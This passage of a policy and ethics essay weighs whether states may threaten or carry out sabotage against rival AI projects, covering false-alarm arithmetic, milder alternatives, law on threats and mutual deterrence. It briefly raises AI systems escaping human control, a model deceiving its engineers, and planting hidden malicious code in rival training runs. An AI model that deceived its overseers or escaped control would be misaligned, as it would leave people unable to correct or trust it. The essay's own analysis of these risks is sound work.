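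Fearon also doubts that enormous wealth would give a state a decisive advantage. North Korea's economy is minuscule next to those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that a decisive advantage from AGI is too unlikely to warrant pre-emptive attacks. But he says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own, so his argument applies only to the fear that one state will dominate others. It is also less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, which would have more to fear from a dominant state and are mostly less able to sabotage its AI projects.

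He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control a country's missiles. He argues that if we may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, the only rational course is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is a useful check on a government that argues from what a superintelligence could conceivably do, because the same reasoning would require it to shut down its own laboratories.

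*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security report in which Jacob Stokes made his proposal about strikes, is also cautious about whether AGI would bring dominance. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and the AGI would have to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The report concludes that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. It separately lists large-scale loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power. But its doubts are about AGI and apply less strongly to a superintelligence.

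Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that competition forces militaries to adapt, which limits the easy victories available even to a perfect intelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance unevenly, with long delays while people test discoveries and build factories. None of these writers shows that dominance is impossible. But anyone who justifies a missile strike by the fear of dominance has to explain why nuclear deterrence would fail. Few advocates of such strikes have explained this in as much detail as Fearon gives in arguing that deterrence would hold.

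### When states are likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when a government would be tempted to use preventive force over AGI. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

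Their framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power that the state expects, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. *Import AI 430*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, quotes these variables from the later version. Leaders are most tempted to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

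The framework helps predict what governments might do, but its variables only partly match the moral questions. The size of the expected shift affects how grave the danger is, and sabotage that would not work is hard to justify. But the losses an attacker weighs are mainly its own. All four variables could favor sabotage by a government that planned to kill a thousand people who had done nothing to endanger it.

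The finding about monopolies weakens the hope that threats of sabotage will mostly protect the weak. A state that attacks to remain the only one with AGI cannot claim to fear domination, because it is the state others have reason to fear. It might still argue that a careless latecomer could lose control of its AI. That could be true, but the leader would have a strong interest in believing it, and would need evidence about the latecomer's safety practices rather than its progress.

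### How near the red line is

AI engineers depended heavily on coding agents by October 2026, so Hendrycks and Khoja's red line of fully automated research may be close. Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection made very different forecasts in 2025. Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s. The dependence on coding agents fits Brundage's forecast better, though people may still choose the experiments even if AI does most of the programming.

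If the leading laboratories are all nearing the threshold for sabotage at the same time, a government that lowers it from fully automated to "mostly automated" research might find that its own companies have crossed it. If it keeps the threshold at full automation, it will have trouble seeing when anyone crosses it. MIRI explains that AI systems improve in broad ways, so a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever the company intended. MIRI adds that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they can keep making it more capable after training by giving it new tools and methods.

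A laboratory could therefore start a recursion without a new training run, by putting many existing models to work on research. A defender that watched only for giant training runs would miss it. Brundage also doubts that external signs alone will show what anyone is using computing power for. A power plant and rows of cooling towers show that a facility is large, but to learn what is happening inside, the defender needs access to the facility's records, a spy or the rival's cooperation.

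CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event. If so, the defender cannot wait for a warning as clear as bombers lining up on a runway, and will have to decide whether to sabotage a project on evidence that it is more automated than it was a month earlier.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The earlier example of mistaken spies showed that alarms are less reliable when dangerous projects are rare. More generally, let b be the share of suspected projects that really are dangerous, d the chance that the defender's spies detect a dangerous one, and f the chance that they raise an alarm over a harmless one. The share of alarms that are correct is

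$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

Suppose that 10 percent of suspected projects are dangerous, that spies detect 80 percent of those, and that they raise false alarms over 10 percent of the rest. Out of 100 suspected projects, the spies will correctly report 8 and wrongly report 9. If the defender sabotages every project they report, about 47 percent of the projects it sabotages will be dangerous. If only 1 percent of suspected projects are dangerous, that figure drops to about 7 percent, even though the spies are equally accurate.

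Progress in AI may raise b, the share of suspected projects that are dangerous, because more laboratories will be close to a recursion. It may also raise f, the false-alarm rate, because a laboratory where AI does 95 percent of the research is easy to mistake for one where AI does all of it. If half of the suspected projects were dangerous, 89 percent of alarms would be correct at the original false-alarm rate, but only 67 percent would be correct if that rate had risen to 40 percent.

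Whether these odds are good enough depends partly on how likely disaster is if nobody intervenes. In the earlier example, the disaster does 100 units of harm, quiet sabotage does 5, and the sabotage works four times in five. Suppose that 30 percent of recursions would end in disaster. Acting on an alarm that is correct 47 percent of the time then prevents about 11 units of harm on average, more than the 5 it causes. If the alarm is correct only 7 percent of the time, acting on it prevents fewer than 2. Someone who shares Barnett and Scher's pessimism might think that 90 percent of recursions would end in disaster. Even the less reliable alarm would then be just worth acting on, although more than nine in ten of the projects the defender wrecked would have been harmless.

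A standing threat makes this worse. A government that has threatened to sabotage any project that sets off an alarm has committed itself to acting on false alarms too, and its reputation will suffer if it hesitates. Without that commitment, it could weigh everything it knows about a particular facility, including the fact that its spies have been wrong before.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated reviews. If the defender reviews a harmless project every three months, with an independent 10 percent chance of error each time, the project has a 72 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm within three years. Its owners would probably lose their work even though they had done everything the defender asked. This weakens deterrence, since a rival that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to avoid crossing the red line.

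The defender could require a second, independent check with the same error rates. If 10 percent of suspected projects are dangerous, 88 percent of those flagged by both checks are dangerous. If only 1 percent are, the figure is 39 percent, up from 7 percent with one check, so most of the sabotage would still hit harmless projects. Requiring both checks also raises the share of dangerous projects missed from 20 to 36 percent. In practice, two checks are rarely independent. If both agencies rely on the same defector, the second check adds almost nothing.

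A more defensible threat would therefore cover fewer cases. The defender could announce that after an alarm it will first accuse the rival privately and demand records, and will sabotage the project only if the rival cannot or will not answer. A guilty rival could use that time to copy its models elsewhere, so the defender could not offer this step when a recursion might finish in days. If the recursion would take months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, skipping the accusation is hard to excuse.

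### Milder means

The milder alternatives to sabotage depend on what the defender fears. If it fears domination, it can protect itself without touching the rival's project. Fearon's decoys and hidden weapons would provide some of that protection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to disperse and harden their own so that neither could gain much by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to slow its research. These measures cost money and may fail, but they wrong nobody. A government that could afford them but chose sabotage because it was cheaper would not have used force as a last resort.

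Decoys would be useless against an AI that nobody controls. But the rival has as much to lose from such an AI as the defender does, so the defender can try showing the rival the evidence. Engineers who would dismiss a request to let another country catch up might listen to a demonstration that their model was deceiving them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The rival may still suspect a trick or believe that its own safety methods are better.

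Whether theft is a reasonable alternative to sabotage depends on whether a government fears domination or loss of control. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. For a government that fears domination, a successful theft is milder than a strike because it would restore some balance without destroying anything. But if the government fears loss of control, theft is worse than doing nothing, because two countries would then be running the dangerous system.

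Governments also have diplomatic options. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A state that had never raised its worries through that channel could not easily call sabotage a last resort. A state might still be justified in acting while talks continued if the danger was close enough, because just agreeing on an agenda can take longer than some forecasters expect a recursion to take.

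A cyberattack is usually the mildest attack that could work. Wilkins quotes Stokes's suggestion that it might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and wouldn't need missiles to stop it. But Barnett and Scher observe that laboratories would have to keep terrorists out while remaining open to attack by foreign governments, and no laboratory can be confident of meeting both conditions.

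Delay may also do harm. Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection she wrote with colleagues, that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. If she is right, sabotage that slows a project by two years prolongs that uncertainty by two years. Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of the race, which pushes companies to cut corners. His argument seems stronger where the fear is loss of control, since a government that understood its rival's AI perfectly would gain little if the rival did not understand it.

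### The people at the site

The staff of a large AI facility differ greatly in their responsibility for what it does. A chief scientist who has read the warnings and orders the recursion anyway may be morally liable to lose years of work, and perhaps more. A cleaner, or a technician who replaces broken chips on the night shift, may not know what the chips are computing. An attack that only corrupts a model does little harm to any of them, but a missile kills whoever is nearest, regardless of their responsibility.

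Mueller, like Delaney, counts researchers among the possible targets of preventive attack, and he also includes investors. The case for killing researchers is weak even if some of them are responsible for a serious danger. Their colleagues can usually continue the work, so one death may delay it very little. The assassin also can't know what the victim has argued for inside the laboratory, and the most influential senior scientist on a reckless project may be the only person trying to slow it down.

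Saboteurs who enter the building may also have to get past guards. A guard who shoots at an intruder is protecting the project, but he probably believes he is stopping a burglar, and usually he would be right. He has therefore done little to make himself liable to be killed. If the saboteurs can't get in without killing guards, they have to justify those deaths as they would justify killing bystanders, by the size of the disaster and the lack of any other way to prevent it. This is another reason to prefer an attack through the software.

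False alarms increase the number of people killed for each dangerous project hit. Suppose that each missile strike kills ten people. If 47 percent of strikes hit dangerous projects, about 21 people die for each dangerous project hit. If 7 percent do, more than 130 die, most of whom worked at places that threatened nobody. A strike that seems proportionate against a real recursion may not seem so as one of a series of strikes on whatever sets off an alarm.

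An attack on a data center can harm users hundreds of miles away. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers interrupted banking in the Emirates, and a company that trains its models on the same site as its cloud services exposes its customers to the same risk. A saboteur can corrupt a model without touching the hospital records on the next row of servers. Cutting the power shuts down both, and a fire may destroy records that exist nowhere else. A rival that deliberately put its most dangerous project beside a hospital's servers would share the blame for the harm to patients, but the patients would be no more liable than before.

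Even an attack that affects only the model can endanger people if it goes undetected. Delaney mentions that China might plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which could stop the United States from trusting its own models with military work. If the developers never found the code, they might put a corrupted system in charge of something important. A defender who feared domination might accept that risk, but one who feared loss of control would defeat its own purpose by making a powerful AI harder to control. Falsely claiming to have planted code is a better tactic because it would damage nothing, though it would work only until engineers had checked the model thoroughly.

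### Who may decide

The governments best able to sabotage an AI project are mostly those with projects of their own. If the United States or China wrecked the other's training run, its own companies would benefit even if the run was harmless, so neither government is a good judge of whether the other's projects may be sabotaged. The UN Security Council would not help much, since each could veto a resolution against itself.

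Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2023 *TIME* article that governments agree to and enforce a moratorium on the most advanced AI development. MIRI quotes him as writing that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined the agreement. MIRI adds that the proposal assumes governments can monitor progress and stop it before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems.

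Yudkowsky's airstrike could do the same damage as one that a frightened government orders on its own, but Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that enforcement is critically different from pre-emption. Enforcement responds to a violation of well-defined standards, whereas a pre-emptive strike happens partly because no such standards exist. He would begin by cutting off chip supplies, disabling chips remotely, and imposing tariffs and embargoes. He reserves military threats by a coalition of compliant states for extreme cases, in which a violation leads to a clear and imminent threat. One of his examples is an AI project that removes human oversight from high-risk research, which is close to Hendrycks and Khoja's red line.

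An agreement would strengthen the case for sabotage. A member that breaks a rule it accepted has done something wrong before anyone attacks it, so the defenders' case doesn't rest entirely on a prediction. If the other members have halted their own projects, they are also not acting to protect a lead. Inspections would improve the evidence too. If they cut false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, and 1 percent of suspected projects are dangerous, about 45 percent of alarms would be correct instead of 7 percent. If 10 percent of suspected projects are dangerous, 90 percent of alarms would be correct. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be stronger evidence against a government that had promised to admit them.

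Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a narrower "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing civilian from military AI. That might be easier to negotiate, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of its AI.

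Yudkowsky's proposal is harder to justify when applied to countries that never joined the coalition. They have broken no promise, so the coalition, like a single state, could justify attacking them only by the danger. It could still argue that it had given public warning, pooled its evidence and accepted the same limits itself. If its members had kept advanced AI for themselves and forbidden it to everyone else, an outsider could fairly answer that they were defending a monopoly.

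Even a member's violation does not prove that its project is dangerous. An agreement might limit the number of advanced chips in one place, because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. A member that exceeded the limit to forecast the weather would have broken the agreement without endangering anyone. Bombing its facility to discourage others would be punishment, and the forecasters would have strong grounds to object. Brundage avoids this problem by restricting force to clear and imminent threats. However, a coalition that followed this rule would sometimes have to tolerate a known violation while it tried sanctions, and other members might conclude that the limit was not serious.

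Barnett and Scher compare a coordinated international halt with a world in which states hold back AI by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt and high under the threats, and the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt and medium under the threats. These ratings are their own judgments. They favor the halt, though they admit that it would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. The low risk of war depends on members rarely breaking the agreement. If the United States or China did break it, its missiles would be as dangerous to a coalition as to a single attacker, and some members of the coalition might object to bombing data centers because they had agreed only to inspect them.

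## Whether a justified strike makes the threat permissible

Suppose the defender has answered every objection to sabotaging the desert facility. A recursion there would endanger everyone, nothing milder would stop it, and corrupting the model would hurt nobody. If the defender would be right to sabotage the facility, it seems natural to conclude that the defender may also threaten to do so.

The Wrongful Intentions Principle doesn't imply that a threat is permissible if the strike would be justified, because the principle only implies that some intentions are wrong. Similarly, a rule against driving drunk doesn't imply that every sober driver is driving well. Intending a permissible act could still be wrong because, as Kavka pointed out, intentions have effects separate from those of the act. Announcing the intention has further effects, because the rival responds to the threat.

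### What the law says about threats

The best-known official statement on the subject is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against other states, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authority. The Court wrote that if using force in a given case would be illegal "for whatever reason", then "the threat to use such force will likewise be illegal." It noted that no state had argued otherwise, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence.

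This is close to a legal version of the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and it leaves the same gap. The sentence makes it illegal to threaten illegal force, but leaves open whether threatening legal force is legal. Green and Grimal (2011), in *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense Under International Law*, read the opinion as also implying that a state may lawfully threaten whatever force it could lawfully use, and they report that most of the few lawyers who have written on the question agree. They may be right about the law, but the law permits many things that are morally wrong.

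Even as law, the opinion does little to support MAIM. One of the Court's examples of an illegal threat is a threat of force that pressures another state "to follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". The rival could say that developing AI is such a path. The defender would then have to claim self-defense, which it can't do before an armed attack occurs, on a strict reading of the Charter. A threat to corrupt a model might fall outside the Charter's ban, which covers only armed force, but it is unclear whether sabotage through software counts as armed force.

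The Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defense, when its survival is at stake. That leaves room to argue that a state could do so if a rival's superintelligence would put its survival at stake, but the Court did not give permission.

Some lawyers object to judging threats by the same rules as force. Green and Grimal agree with the legal scholar Romana Sadurska that a threat can't be as destructive as the force it promises, so they think the rules of self-defense need some adjustment for threats. In *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, Roscini (2007) thinks lawyers should ask what a threat is for and what it leads to, including whether it helps to maintain a minimum of world order. But he still links the legality of a threat to the legality of the force, as the Court does, because he defines a prohibited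 threat as a promise of *unlawful* force.

Judging threats by their consequences will often make them look better than force, but not always. Roscini quotes a member of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts international law, as saying in 1950 that a threat might be more treacherous than an attack. An aggressor that gets what it wants by threatening avoids the risk it would run by attacking.

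### Arguments that begin with the threat

Kavka and the Court both begin with the act and ask what its wrongness implies about the threat, but some philosophers of punishment begin with the threat. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, argues that people may threaten potential attackers because they have a right to protect themselves, and that the right to punish comes from the right to threaten. Cogley, in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, calls this the "auto-retaliator" argument, after an imagined device that automatically makes anyone who attacks you suffer for it. If you may switch the device on to protect yourself, an attacker who sets it off has no complaint, and perhaps he has none if you have to inflict the suffering yourself.

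*Contrived Defenses* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2022) asks whether someone may threaten more force than he may use, and whether a sincere threat, if it fails, makes it permissible to use that force. A homeowner normally may not kill a burglar just to save a television, but it may be permissible to threaten to. In some practices, a warning also seems to help justify the force that follows. Finkelstein (2022) notes in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a common rule requires people to ask for stolen property back before taking it by force.

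In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell (2022) says it is not obvious how warning someone that we will harm her bears on whether we may then do so, although he goes on to defend deterrent violence by arguing roughly that it does. A bank robber who announces that he will shoot anyone who moves doesn't gain a right to shoot. At most, then, a warning can help to justify harming someone who had no right to do what the warning forbade.

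In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander makes that one of his two conditions. The other is that the wrongdoer had adequate notice. Suppose a burglar calls to say he has a weak heart and will probably die if he has to search your house for your valuables. You hide them anyway, and he dies looking. Alexander thinks few people would call this excessive punishment for burglary. He says the same of a castle owner who refuses to drain his moat for a trespasser who can't swim.

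Alexander then imagines a satellite that detects every crime and disintegrates anyone who knowingly commits one without an excuse, even for overparking. He argues that the satellite is no more excessive than the moat if everyone knows about it. If he is right, a legislature that gave fair warning might even have been entitled to hang pickpockets, because it was preventing theft rather than giving thieves what they deserved.

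One difference is that nobody can stop the satellite once it has detected a crime, whereas a judge can decide not to hang a pickpocket. Alexander asks, without settling the question, what the castle owner should do if he comes home to find crocodiles attacking a forewarned trespasser and has a whistle that would call them off. Nino (1986) replies that in ordinary punishment the voluntary acts of judges and prison wardens are closer to the harm than the offender's act. This difference seems important, because if the owner can save the trespasser by blowing a whistle, having posted a clear warning is a poor excuse for not doing so.

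A government that threatens sabotage can still call it off after the rival crosses the red line, just as the whistle can call off the crocodiles. But unlike the crocodiles' attack on a helpless man, the sabotage would still prevent a disaster. The government would therefore have a reason to go ahead even if it had given no warning. It needs Alexander's argument only if it wants to do more harm than stopping the project requires.

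Even then, Alexander's argument would justify little, because his devices harm only people who know they are doing wrong and know what will happen to them. It doesn't justify a missile that kills a technician who doesn't know what the chips are computing. It justifies threats against cities even less, because most of the inhabitants have broken no rule. His satellite also identifies criminals without error, whereas the defender's spies might easily mistake an ordinary training run for a recursion.

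*Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (Otsuka, 1996) reports Quinn's view that the right of self-protection does not allow people to punish an aggressor solely to deter others, since that would use him as a means. Otsuka disagrees with this view. If Quinn is right, a government could not justify destroying a laboratory's harmless equipment just to deter other laboratories, even if that laboratory had once broken the rules.

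In these arguments, a threat is a form of self-protection, so whether someone may make it should depend on how well it protects them and what else they could do. Elzein emphasizes in *Deterrence and Self-Defence* that harming someone in self-defense is justified only if there are no relatively harmless alternatives. Elzein also observes that there are few harmless ways to stop a dangerous person but many to prevent crime. Similarly, sabotage may be the only way to stop a recursion once it has begun, but a government deciding years earlier whether to threaten sabotage may have many other options.

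### The comparison with blackmail

Blackmail is the usual example of a threat that is wrong even though the threatened act is permissible. If you discover that your neighbor is having an affair, perhaps you may either tell his wife or keep quiet. You may also ask him for a loan. But you may not threaten to tell his wife unless he pays you.

Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong. One plausible explanation is that you would be selling something that isn't yours to sell. If his wife ought to know, you would be taking money to hide it from her. If she has no claim to know, you would be charging him to avoid a harm you have no good reason to cause.

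In a 1952 report that Roscini quotes, the UN Secretary-General used the word "blackmail" for threats of force by someone who might not intend to carry them out. He was using the word loosely, since the force itself might well be wrong too. A stricter comparison, with blackmail in which the threat is wrong but the threatened act is permissible, is more useful for threats of sabotage because it draws attention to what the defender is demanding.

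If the defender demands only that the rival not start a recursion, its threat is less like blackmail than like telling a neighbor you will report him if he keeps pouring paint into the river. You are not selling your silence, because once he stops, you have no reason to report him.

The threat becomes blackmail if the defender demands lower tariffs or a share of the rival's technology. Suppose the defender warns that the recursion might kill everyone, but offers not to sabotage it in return for a copy of the model. If the defender believes this warning, it is offering to leave everyone else in danger in exchange for the model. If it doesn't, it never had a justification for sabotage.

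Demands for inspection lie in between. Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence can pressure reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements", though the rival may not see the arrangement as a win. Still, an inspection can show whether there is any danger, so the demand is related to the reason for the sabotage. The defender could not justify the demand this way if its inspectors used their visits to copy the rival's chip designs.

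### Whether the threat would make the danger smaller

A threat that makes only reasonable demands can still do more harm than good. Supporters of MAIM expect it to bring inspection and restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to open their data centers to inspectors without a strong reason, and that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspection and a way to enforce a halt. Without it, Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive race between heavily protected projects that would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation."

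Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects the threat itself to cause panic. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. Each side would also watch the other so intensely that misunderstandings would be very likely. In his view, MAIM reverses what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither nuclear power had much reason to strike first because doing so could not protect it. MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first.

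Mazarr adds that the United States and China do not yet seem to expect a moment when one of them is suddenly defeated. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual. A serious American threat to sabotage any recursion might persuade them that such a moment is coming.

A rival that takes the threat seriously may respond by hiding its project or making it harder to damage. The defender therefore has to compare the threat with saying nothing and being ready to sabotage the project anyway. As before, let H be the harm of the disaster and S the harm of the sabotage, and let p and q be the chances that the rival goes ahead without and with the threat. Let r be the chance that sabotage works against a rival that has had no warning, and t the chance that it works against one that has prepared for it. The threat lowers the expected harm when

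$$q\,[\,S+(1-t)H\,] < p\,[\,S+(1-r)H\,]$$

Suppose that H is 100 and S is 5, that the threat cuts the chance of a recursion from 50 percent to 30, and that unannounced sabotage would work 80 percent of the time. If the warned rival's preparations reduce that success rate to 50 percent, the expected harm is 16.5 with the threat and 12.5 without it. The threat would then make a disaster more likely, even though it deters two recursions in five. If the preparations reduce the success rate only to 70 percent, the expected harm with the threat falls to 10.5. The threat is worth making if the success rate stays above about 63 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about MAIM may simply be guessing differently about how well a warned rival could protect itself.

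There is also a moral reason to give a warning. A state that secretly intends to wreck any recursion gives its rivals no chance to avoid the loss, when a warning might have led them to choose a safer method. This is much of the appeal of Alexander's notice condition. A defender that is going to act anyway should usually say so, unless the warning would make the disaster considerably harder to prevent.

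It would be hard to learn from experience whether the threat was working. Roscini mentions a suggestion that threats meant to prevent an act seem to succeed more often than threats meant to force one partly because nobody was going to perform some of the forbidden acts anyway. If the defender makes its threat and no recursion follows for two years, its officials will probably take the credit. But the rival may have had trouble obtaining chips, or may have moved its research to a building the defender hasn't found.

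### Riding out the race instead

Frelinger and Mueller offer an alternative that does not require threatening anyone's AI project. In April 2026 they proposed an "AGI Rideout" strategy for the United States, inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race.

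The strategy still involves deterrence, because it tries to discourage attacks that new AI capabilities might tempt a rival to make. But it would threaten a response to aggression rather than to research, so a rival that trained a powerful model and attacked nobody would not face retaliation. This avoids most of the problem of false alarms, since it is much easier to tell whether a country has launched missiles than whether its AI systems are designing their successors.

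Mazarr wants governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and he would add better intelligence and continued American research to those promises. He admits that the promises alone would not create much trust, but governments could build on them. He also wants the United States to keep the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no state could expect to get away with an attack that its superintelligence had made possible.

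If Rideout would protect the defender about as well as the threat, Elzein's condition counts strongly against the threat, because the defender would be risking a war to prevent something it could survive. Even if it would be right to sabotage the rival's project in an emergency, it might still be wrong to spend the preceding years threatening to do so instead of preparing to manage without sabotage.

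Like Fearon's decoys, Rideout would be little use against a superintelligence that nobody controls. It would not change the pace of research, so each laboratory would remain as likely to lose control as before. A government that fears that loss of control has reason to seek a common halt, and perhaps to support threats that would enforce one.

Following both strategies at once would also be difficult. Rideout recommends making AI facilities hard to destroy, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a country dispersed its data centers because it feared an attack, its rival might think it was preparing to start a recursion while safe from attack.

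### When both sides threaten

MAIM is supposed to be mutual, so the rival would also threaten the defender's projects. Root begins with a simple model in which the United States and China each choose once whether to sabotage the other. Cooperation would produce the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging no matter what the other does, so both sabotage.

The following invented payoffs have this structure.

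| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender holds back** | 3 each | defender 1, rival 4 |
| **Defender sabotages** | defender 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

Root also considers repeated play, which can change the result. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *c* that the two countries will face each other again, and that one act of sabotage would end cooperation for good. A country that commits sabotage gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so holding back is better when *c* is greater than one half. But if both countries think superintelligence is close and will settle the contest, neither will expect many more rounds, so the prospect of future sabotage would do least to restrain them at the most dangerous time.

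If the defender may sabotage the rival's project, it is not obvious whether the rival may protect it. In ordinary self-defense, a mugger may not fight back against a victim who uses reasonable force, because he can stop his attack and avoid being hurt. By the same reasoning, a government that knows its recursive AI development endangers everyone should shut it down rather than defend it.

*Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory* (Ristroph 2009) discusses Thomas Hobbes's view that people may resist even justified punishment. This view is most persuasive when someone's life is in danger. We can hardly expect a guard to stand still while a saboteur shoots at him, even if the sabotage would prevent a global catastrophe. But losing a training run doesn't threaten a government's survival, so the government can't use this argument to justify shooting down the defender's aircraft.

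The rival has a much better case if its project is harmless. The defender may have good evidence of a recursion and still be mistaken. In that case, the rival's engineers have done nothing to make themselves liable to lose their work, and they may keep the saboteurs out by any proportionate means, even if the saboteurs are acting reasonably. Similarly, you may push away a stranger who sincerely mistakes you for a kidnapper. Inspections would make such conflicts less common, but without them, both sides might be acting reasonably when they start to fight.

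The case is harder when both countries are running a recursion and both projects are dangerous. Each may then have good reason to stop the other's project, and neither has good reason to protect its own. If both acts of sabotage succeeded without starting a war, the result would be nearly as good as if both countries had stopped voluntarily, though neither government would deserve much credit for it.

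A state with such a project may lack standing to threaten anyone else's. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how much faster research could become. If the American government threatened to sabotage a Chinese recursion while American companies pursued their own, China could reasonably ask why the rule applied only to China.

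Hypocrisy does not always make an act wrong. An arsonist, for example, does nothing wrong by putting out a fire that someone else started. So a government with a reckless project of its own might still be permitted to stop a rival's project if doing so made everyone safer. But when it makes a threat, the government also demands that its rival obey a rule, and that demand is hard to justify while the government is breaking the rule itself. The rival is also less likely to comply, since stopping would leave it exposed to the same kind of danger from the government's project.

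The government can restore much of its standing by offering to follow the same rule. It could promise not to start a recursion if the rival doesn't, admit inspectors on the same terms, and accept that its own facilities may be sabotaged if it cheats. Supporters of MAIM can fairly say that their proposal already moves toward this, because they want every country's projects to remain visible and vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also think that carefully designed deterrence might be acceptable alongside cooperation. They emphasize that a country can influence whether its opponent races. A country that threatens its opponent's laboratories while speeding up its own is likely to encourage the opponent to race.
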